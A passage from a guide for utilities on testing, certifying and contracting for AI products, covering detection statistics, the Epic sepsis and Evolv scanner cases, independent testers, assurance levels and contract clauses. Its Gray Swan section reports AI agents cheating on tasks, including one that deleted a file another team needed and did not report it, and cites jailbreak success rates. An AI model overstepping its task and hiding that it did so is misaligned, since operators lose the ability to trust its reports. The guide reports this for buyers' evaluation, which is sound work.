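- **Pool its records with other utilities.** If five companies have 20 failures each and the tool catches 90 of the 100, the interval narrows to about 82 to 95 percent. The companies have to use the same version of the tool and the same definition of a failure.
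- **Count lesser events.** Overhauls may have found 30 worn bearings that had not yet failed. A tool that can't detect those is unlikely to give 30 days' warning of a breakdown.
- **Measure false alarms.** Healthy machines supply plenty of data on these, even at a small plant.
- **Keep its existing inspections.** They limit the harm from a poor tool while the utility waits for more evidence.

Pooled results can hide large differences between companies. If the tool catches all 20 failures at each of four companies but only 10 of 20 at the fifth, which uses a different make of generator, the total is still 90 out of 100. Each company should therefore also see its own result.

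### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have learned that a vendor's figures can differ greatly from a buyer's. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Random scores would do this 50 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 63 percent.

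The alerts looked worse. At the alert setting the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 percent of them. Only about 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients, 7 percent of all sepsis cases, whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. This may be the most useful number in the study for a buyer, because it comes closest to measuring what the model added to the doctors' own judgment.

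Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The Michigan team had also excluded scores calculated after clinicians intervened.

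The model's inputs may have been another cause. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of the suspicion it was meant to prompt.

Other hospitals' results for the first version ranged from 47 percent, which is worse than a coin toss, to 83 percent, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools, including some unrelated to sepsis, performed worse and much less consistently in outside tests than in Epic's own.

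In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It scored 82 to 92 percent, roughly in line with the 83 to 86 percent Epic had reported, and beat the first version at every site. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

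The new results still give a buyer reasons to run its own trial:

- **The right alert setting varied.** To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or flood its staff with alerts.
- **Most alerts were still false.** At those settings, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.
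- **The test left out some patients.** Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, so the study excluded them. The model therefore gave advance warning of about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there, not 60 percent.

A vendor might similarly exclude generators with missing data, so a power company should ask how many failures the vendor left out when calculating the detection rate.

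### The test bench and shadow mode

Engineers can use a test bench to check what happens when the product is connected to a plant, which a replay can't show. They attach the product to real controllers, while a simulator stands in for the generator. They can then cut the network, delay the sensor readings or make the simulated bearing overheat, and can repeat the stress tests for robustness without endangering anything. The guidance notes that virtual controllers make testing faster where the physical effects don't matter, and warns against exposing production data on test systems, which are often less well protected.

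Bench testing a tool that only reads data mainly shows whether the tool overloads the network or slows a controller. A tool that sends commands needs much longer bench testing, because a replay shows what the tool would have recommended but not how the plant would have responded.

The guidance recommends connecting the tool to live data through a design that pushes data out of the OT network and gives the AI no lasting access back into it. This suits shadow mode because the tool then has no path to the equipment.

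Six months of shadow mode will provide little evidence about the detection rate, since the company can expect only about two failures in that time. It will provide much more evidence about false alarms. If the tool raised 27 false alarms in the five-year replay, it should raise about three in six months. If the replay's rate still held, seven or more would occur only about 2 times in 100, so that many would suggest that today's data differs from the historical data or that the replay had a leak.

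The shift staff shouldn't see the outputs, because they may inspect a generator in response to an alarm, and the company can then no longer tell what they would have noticed without it. One engineer outside the shift can read the alarms and step in if any suggests immediate danger.

In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients, so the new version ran live and only the old one ran silently. The live alerts may have led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Because the study used those orders to identify sepsis, the alerts could have made the new version look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

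### Limited live use

NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), a white paper from one of its subcommittees, says that test environments can imitate a production system only up to a point. Past that point, utilities often need small field trials in production, with the risks worked out beforehand.

The power company might begin with four generators whose output it could replace from elsewhere if they failed. It would keep its normal maintenance schedule and add the tool's alarms. The guidance tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's performance drops too low. The company could rely on its usual schedule alone whenever the tool's outputs stop for a day.

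Alarms are harder to verify in live use because engineers act on them. If they replace a bearing after an alarm and the generator keeps running, nobody knows whether it would have failed with the old bearing. The vendor could then count every alarm as a prevented failure. To check such claims, the engineers should photograph and measure every part they remove and record whether it was damaged.

Regulation can also hinder a trial. NERC can waive some of its rules for a field test, but only as part of a project to write or change a standard, and a utility may not know enough about a new technology to propose one. The white paper therefore suggests voluntary trials, called RETINA, that NERC's regional bodies would coordinate. Each would have a set duration, goals and number of participants, any necessary waivers, and rules for sharing results while keeping the utilities' data confidential. The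 paper lists AI among the technologies that could be tested this way.

RETINA was only a concept in the paper, which contains no results from AI trials. Shared trials would particularly help small utilities, which outnumber large ones by more than ten to one and struggle to hire specialists. According to the paper, vendors often install a product for a trial at little or no charge. Even then, the utility should choose the data, the pass marks and the person who counts the results.

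### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells schools, stadiums and hospitals walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and AI to distinguish weapons from other objects. According to the FTC, the company claimed that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors.

Evolv supported these claims with a test of its scanner that a sports security center at the University of Southern Mississippi ran at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanner did relatively well, but kept a 52-page version from the public. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that IPVM, which covers security technology, obtained the longer version after someone mistakenly released it in response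 to a records request. In that version, the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and it detected knives only 58 percent of the time.

Evolv had called the center "fully independent", but *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) recounts the FTC's allegation that the company helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report. A buyer that receives an outside test report should ask for the full version and the names of everyone who designed the test or edited the report.

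Like an alarm threshold on a generator, the scanner's sensitivity setting traded missed detections against false alarms. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the scanners had reportedly missed. When school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The scanner might detect more weapons at one setting and stop fewer people at another, so a buyer needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate from the same setting.

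New York City tried the scanners in its subway for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams hoped that every turnstile would eventually detect guns, according to CBS News. The police published results two months after the pilot ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024). In 2,749 scans at 20 stations, the scanners raised 118 false alarms, about 4.3 percent of scans. Police recovered 12 knives and reported no guns.

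The pilot's numbers don't measure how well the scanner detects guns, though the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". Perhaps nobody carried a gun through, or perhaps the scanner missed several. Officers could have checked how well it detects weapons by sending testers through with disabled guns and knives, without telling the scanner staff when to expect them.

If all 12 knives set off the scanner, about 9 percent of the pilot's alarms were real. A station that scanned 10,000 riders a day with the same false-alarm rate would have to stop about 430 of them because of false alarms. The city could not work out the burden on riders and police from the published figures. The police statement was four sentences long and left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used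 in NYC subway found zero guns*.

In November 2024 Evolv settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. The company said the agency had questioned its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its products, and that it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests. It has kept growing, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

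The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires Evolv to have reliable evidence for any future claim about performance. It also let some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them, but not schools that had taken part in a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The order gives no reason for this exclusion, though those schools had at least had a chance to see how the scanners performed. A trial that reveals little about the product can therefore leave a buyer worse off than no trial, if it later counts against the buyer's claim that the vendor misled it.

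## Using independent testers and certificates

A vendor may answer a buyer's questions with an outside test report or a certificate, and both can be good evidence. An outside tester can examine material that the vendor won't show a customer, and often has skills that a small utility lacks. But buyers also need to check whether the tester is independent, as buyers of Evolv's scanners learned from the disputed stadium test.

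The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supplement a company's expertise. An outsider can also interpret the same evidence differently. METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

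### Testing, audit, assurance and certification

Vendors use these four words loosely. For the water company's pump-failure model, they might mean:

| Term | What the outsider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the product and measures the results | Replays three years of pump records and counts the failures caught |
| Audit | Compares a product or company with set criteria, usually after the fact | Checks whether the vendor followed its own release rules for the current version |
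| Assurance | Examines the results and the process that led to them | Also interviews the developers and the engineers who act on the alarms |
| Certification | States in writing that something meets a standard | Certifies the way the vendor manages its AI work |

The distinction between audit and assurance comes from accounting. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as mostly retrospective and punitive, and assurance as a constructive process that can run throughout development. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" differently, for examinations of a whole company, including its processes. Because usage varies, buyers should judge a report by what the outside assessor did, not by whether it is called an audit or an assurance.

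### How independent is the tester?

The best-documented examples of independent testing come from the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Their arrangements with outside testers show what a utility should look for in a test report on a pump or grid product.

**Who pays.** If the vendor pays, a tester that writes a harsh report may lose its next contract. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testers, asks in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that no payment depend on the findings. Even a tester that charges no fee may have financial ties. Few testers disclose as much about theirs as the nonprofit Transluce. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers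 and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations.

An evaluator's personal ties to the vendor also matter. The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, has a checklist question on whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who recently left the company or hope to join it. One of METR's evaluators at Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist answer was "no". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR revealed more than the question required. A buyer can also ask evaluators to disclose more, such as competing interests from the previous 48 months, the period that the scientific journal PNAS treats as relevant.

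**Who chose the tests.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published. Time for repairs is reasonable, especially for security flaws, but the final report should still describe the original fault. A buyer can also ask for the dated test plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, has testers register their plan in advance, which makes it easier to notice if they later report only favorable results.

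**What access the tester had.** NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site spent reviewing the company's own tests for behavior such as deception. A vendor could truthfully advertise either "employee-level access" or "six weeks on site", and a buyer still wouldn't know which files the testers opened.

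**Redaction rights.** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of what Anthropic removed. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. A utility should insist on at least these rights for any tester whose report it relies on.

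### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies at the frontier of AI, meaning those whose models are no more than a year behind the best:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
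| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, logs and incident records, and interviews across the company | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
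| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

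In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest. In time and access, METR's later work at Anthropic went beyond AAL-1 and came close to AAL-2. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. But METR was investigating how much AI speeds up the company's research, which is a much narrower subject than its safety practices as a whole.

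A utility will rarely see an audit of this kind for an OT product, but it can use the scale to interpret the reports it does receive. If a tester spent three weeks sending inputs to a leak detector through a trial account, the report gives limited assurance, however it is labelled.

Brundage and colleagues also describe how an audit can assess one part of a system correctly but still give a wrong picture of the whole. As with a model card, the customer's product may run on a different model or a later configuration than the one audited. A model that auditors found safe in a chat window may also become dangerous once a vendor connects it to tools that can act. A control-room assistant could go through all three changes between receiving a good audit report and reaching the plant.

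### Carnegie Mellon's prototype

The assurance process that Kim and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University is meant for a wide range of AI systems, so it is closer to what a utility needs. It has four parts:

- **A responsibility matrix** sets out who should be involved at each stage, from deciding why the system is needed to monitoring it in use.
- **An interview protocol** has questions for each group, including managers, developers, the people who use the system and the people it affects.
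- **A maturity matrix** is a rubric for comparing the development process and its results with best practice.
- **A report template** turns the findings into recommendations.

The researchers tried the process on two tools, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the process is sound, comprehensive and usable in different organizations, and that it finds problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assurance needs to be flexible and that its timing matters.

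This evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the process also ran both trials, and neither system controlled physical equipment. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results, and they call for larger and longer studies.

The materials are free, so several utilities could adapt them for a shared review. Interviews can reveal problems that tests miss. Suppose the vendor of the storm-outage tool says dispatchers review every recommendation, but the dispatchers say they have no time for this during a storm. The forecasts may be accurate, but the vendor can't count human review as a safeguard.

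### What model developers promise

A vendor may point out that its model's developer has a frontier safety framework, a published policy for managing catastrophic risks such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

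The study found independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who, as employees, are a weaker check than outsiders. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider", so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken them.

The scores measure written promises, so a company might do better or worse in practice. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. For a utility, the main limitation is the subject matter, as with much of a system card, because even a framework that scored 100 percent would be about preventing catastrophes.

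### What a public tracker tells a utility

Public trackers at least provide measurements. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The test questions are private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents buyers from inspecting them.

Its most useful test for a buyer of AI agents measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the cheating rates included:

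| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large can help a utility choose between two similar products, or give it a reason to ask why a vendor picked a model with a high rate. The exact model name also matters, since three Google models in the table have rates of 8, 19 and 63 percent.

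The tracker can't show how often the vendor's agent will cheat on the utility's work orders, because the vendor adds instructions, tools and permissions that could lower or raise the rate. Blocking the agent from deleting files would prevent it from repeating the storage error, but letting it close work orders would give it a new way to make unfinished work look complete. The utility should test the vendor's product by giving the agent tasks that it can't finish honestly and checking what it reports. The tracker also doesn't cover the small predictive models that many OT vendors train themselves.

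Gray Swan's attack figures need similar care. In its public contest in November 2026, only 0.3 percent of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since its results include a version of one model that carries its own Cygnet label.

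### What each certificate covers

Certificates differ mainly in what they certify, which may be a company, a component or a product:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | In force since December 2023 |
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions carried out by electrical and electronic systems, including their software | Second edition, 2010; a third was in preparation in 2025 |
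| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes ways to use AI in or alongside safety functions | Technical report of January 2024, with no requirements to certify against |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions | Still a draft in 2025 |
| IEEE P8000.1 | A method for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems | Working group approved the first draft in April 2026 |
| A testing firm's own product scheme | Whatever the firm's test program includes | Differs by firm |

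Several of these were due to change, so a buyer should look up the current edition in the publisher's catalog before relying on any of them.

**ISO/IEC 42001** is the certificate an AI vendor is most likely to show. It requires a company to have policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI, and keep improving these practices. Auditors check that the company has this system and that staff follow it. They don't measure how well the product performs, such as how many pump failures it catches, so a certified vendor can still sell an inaccurate model. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, so the buyer should check that its stated scope includes the team behind the product.

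**IEC 61508** covers functional safety, which is much closer to what a plant engineer means by "safe". It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate by testing would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one machine. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and check the system.

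A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete function, such as stopping a pump when pressure gets too high. A certified controller can be part of a SIL 2 function only if the sensor, the valve and the program are also good enough. Vendors can make a controller's certificate seem to cover the whole product. If an AI product includes a SIL 2 controller that enforces the safety envelope, the certificate is good evidence about the controller but not about the AI model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

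The newer documents are meant to fill the gap for AI. **ISO/IEC TR 5469** sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers design a system. A vendor can use these categories to explain its product, but a claim to be "certified to TR 5469" would be a warning sign, because the report contains no requirements. The **ISO/IEC TS 22440** series is meant to supply them. Through the broader **IEEE P8000.1** project, the engineers' association IEEE plans scores for properties such as robustness, safety and transparency, but the standard is still a draft, so a vendor can't yet conform to it.

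**Product schemes** from testing firms such as UL Solutions and the German TÜV companies come closest to certifying the product itself, but their value depends on what is tested. For example, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires the maker to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe. However, it sets no minimum level of driving performance. Other schemes may check only the electrical safety of the hardware that runs the model. The buyer should ask for the test program and the full report as well as the certificate.

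### Common objections to outside testing

Cost is the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Few water companies could pay that to check one product. But these figures are for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI, and a test of one pump model should cost much less. Ten utilities could also split a $300,000 bill and pay $30,000 each. A buyer can run most replay and sensor-fault tests itself and use the outside tester for work that requires access to the vendor's code or records.

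Qualified testers are also scarce, and almost anyone can claim to be qualified. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, recommends professional associations that vet applicants, publish lists of members and expel those who break the rules. The UK's AISI reports that an international network of government AI institutes has completed its first best-practice document for evaluators. Until accreditation is common, a utility may do best to pair an AI tester with an engineering firm that knows the equipment, because neither is likely to understand both the AI and the equipment.

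If a vendor objects that outsiders may leak trade secrets, the audit can use the same limits that protect documents, such as reading them on the vendor's premises. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. A utility can likewise treat the vendor's claim as unsupported.

The hardest problem is that any update can make a result out of date, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when, for example, the model or its tools change. The tester could also give the utility a few of its test cases to rerun after each update. A changed result would show that the old report no longer applies, but the report could be out of date even if the results stay the same.

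The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. This could happen in purchasing if a buyer accepts a certificate instead of running its own trial, and the vendor later cites the certificate as proof that it took reasonable care. A certificate can reduce the buyer's testing, but only for the items it covers.

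### Questions to ask about a certificate or test report

*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works, recommends that every evaluation report give the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access, the safeguards on the process and the arrangements for review. A buyer can turn these headings, and the problems above, into questions:

| Question | Answer that should worry the buyer |
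|---|---|
| Does it cover the company, a component or the whole product? | "Our controller is certified, so the system is safe" |
| Which version and settings did the tester examine? | "The latest version at the time" |
| Who paid, and what other ties does the tester have to the vendor or its rivals? | "They're an independent firm" |
| Who chose the tests and pass marks, and when? | The vendor did, after seeing early results |
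| What could the tester see, and what did it ask for and not get? | "Full access", with no list |
| Who could change or withhold the report? | The vendor, and the tester may not mention it |
| Did the conditions resemble the buyer's plant? | The tester used only the vendor's sample data |
| Who accredited the tester, and for this kind of work? | An accreditation for a different standard |
| What would make the result lapse? | "It's valid for three years", whatever the vendor changes |

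## Putting the evidence into the contract and checking after delivery

Even a good test report describes only one version of a product under one set of conditions, and the vendor can change the product a week after the sale. Unless the contract says otherwise, the buyer may have no right to keep the old version, repeat the tests or get a refund. The best time to negotiate these rights is before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

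### The joint guidance's demands on vendors

CISA and its partners list six things that operators should demand from OT vendors. A demand binds a vendor only if the buyer writes it into the contract. The buyer should also work out how it would notice a breach, because a promise that the vendor can break unseen offers little protection. For the water company's burst detector, the clauses might be:

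| Demand | Example of a clause | How the company would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Details of AI features | The vendor lists every function that uses AI and what it can do | A release note or a new screen reveals a function missing from the list |
| SBOM and model supply chain | Each release comes with an SBOM that states where every model runs | The product sends traffic to a host that isn't on the list |
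| Notice of improper outputs | The vendor reports any fault that could hide a burst within 72 hours of learning of it | Another customer mentions a fault that the vendor already knew about |
| Limits on data use | The vendor uses the company's data only to run this product, and stores it in a named country | Network traffic shows where data first goes; only the vendor's records can show what happens to it later |
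| Operation without a constant connection | The detector works for 30 days without the internet | The company unplugs a copy on the test bench |
| Power to switch AI off | The company can turn off any AI feature itself, and the rest of the product keeps working | The company tries it, and checks after each update that the feature is still off |

The notice clause needs narrower wording than the agencies use. They want vendors to disclose "an indication that the AI can provide improper advice". Any language model can give improper advice, so a vendor could say so once in the manual and claim to have complied. A vendor can break even a well-drafted notice clause without the buyer noticing, because the evidence is in other customers' complaints. Customers can catch some breaches by forming a group to compare the faults they find.

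The limit on data use is even harder to enforce. CISA and its partners warn that pressure or flow readings may persist in a model that a vendor trains on them. Deleting the files at the end of the contract won't undo the training, so the clause has to forbid such training from the start.

### Clauses that keep the evidence valid

The guidance also tells operators to cover audits and incident response in their cloud contracts. An audit clause should let the buyer, or a tester it chooses, see the vendor's test results, change log and training records within a set time, such as ten working days. The buyer will notice a breach only if it uses this right, so it should request some of these records every year, even when it doesn't suspect a breach.

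The vendor must keep logs for as long as the buyer's slowest investigation or audit takes, and should hand them over when the contract ends. Once a quarter, the buyer can ask the vendor to reconstruct a few of the oldest outputs the log-retention clause covers, to check that the logs for those outputs still exist before it needs them.

A version-freeze clause requires the vendor to keep the tested version in service until the buyer accepts a new one. The buyer can check a local model for changes by comparing its hash, and a remote one by repeating a fixed set of questions. The clause needs an exception for urgent security fixes, so that known vulnerabilities don't stay open during the freeze. It also needs an end date, because a vendor that rents its model from a developer can't keep a version the developer has retired.

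For all other updates, the buyer might ask for 30 days' notice, a list of what will change, and a test copy of the new version. If the version number or the fixed answers changed without notice, the buyer would know that the vendor had breached the contract.

Remedies should depend on a result that the buyer can measure by itself. The vendor promised that its model would catch 80 percent of pump failures, and catching 27 or fewer of 40 would refute that claim. The contract could then give the vendor 30 days to fix the model, during which the company pays nothing for it. If the model fails a second test, the company could leave with a refund, its data and its logs. The company took three years to accumulate those 40 failures and can't wait that long to learn that an update has damaged the model, so it should keep a set of past failures that the vendor has never seen and replay them after every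 update.

Vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees, which is far less than a burst main can cost. For most buyers, the right to end the contract early is worth more than the compensation.

### Three templates and their status

A buyer doesn't have to write all this from scratch. IEEE 3119-2025 is an active, 177-page standard on buying AI that costs about $172 (IEEE, 2025). It guides a purchasing team through defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. The standard mainly covers process, so a utility will need another source for contract wording.

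The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are closer to what a utility needs. The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The supplier keeps the automatic logs under its control for the whole contract and then hands them over. If it has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must correct the problem immediately and tell the buyer. An annex sets out the required accuracy, and a utility could put its restated claim there.

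The clauses are weaker on updates. They require a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the supplier planned for in its original assessment. A scheduled retraining might therefore not count, however much it changed the outputs. A utility could replace the definition with "any change to the model, its instructions or its settings".

The Commission calls the EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding, and they are intended for public bodies. But IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as fast becoming a reference for private contracts too. A lighter version covers AI that isn't high-risk.

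The US federal clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and already binds some vendors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, issued it as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would not cover an agency's purchase of a small model to predict pump failures.

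Several of its terms are still worth copying. Vendors must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time. The vendor must also report within seven days any material change that makes the outputs less accurate or weakens the safeguards. That isn't enough for a utility, because its operators could rely on an untested model for up to a week before they hear of the change. The vendor also decides whether a change has made the model worse, so a vendor that doesn't test its updates may report nothing.

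### How an update escapes the change process

A utility's change process usually starts when someone asks permission to install or alter something. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can update it without anyone at the utility making that request. The next morning, the control-room assistant might rank the same faults in a different order. The software on the utility's computers hasn't changed, so comparing it with the recorded baseline won't reveal the update.

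The grid standard on configuration changes does not easily close this gap. A later version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, gives software and firmware updates as examples of changes that may alter how cybersecurity controls behave, but a new model that gives worse maintenance advice may not affect any security control. Extending the baseline to the vendor's servers would also be difficult. A contributor to Energy Central argues that cloud providers will never be able to supply the device-by-device evidence the standard requires.

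The utility can instead keep a baseline of the product's behavior. It saves the product's answers to 50 fixed test cases, along with the model version, instructions, data sources, permissions and active features. It reruns the test cases every night and opens a change request itself if the answers differ by more than they did in the trial.

AI can change unnoticed in ways other than updates. Brager, writing for Ampyx Cyber, says a vendor may activate extra functions in software that passed the utility's review long ago, or staff may give an approved tool access to more data. Catching these changes starts with an inventory of every AI tool, what it connects to and who uses it.

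AI can also enter an organization without a purchasing review. A free trial or a cheap subscription may need no tender, and a feature added in an update may not look like a purchase. A public body's usual buying process may not suit AI either. IEEE Standards Association's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* argues that traditional government procurement is no longer fit for such technology. There is little research on how public bodies buy AI, and Waters and Miller call the buying of high-risk AI an "unexplored greenfield".

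A contract can require the vendor to keep new AI features off until the utility turns them on. The utility can require the same review for turning on a feature as for buying a product. A contract can't stop an employee from signing up for a free trial, so the utility can also look for AI use that bypassed review by checking card payments and network traffic to well-known AI services.

### When to repeat the tests

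Rerunning every test after every change would cost too much, so the contract and the utility's own procedures should link each kind of change to particular tests:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
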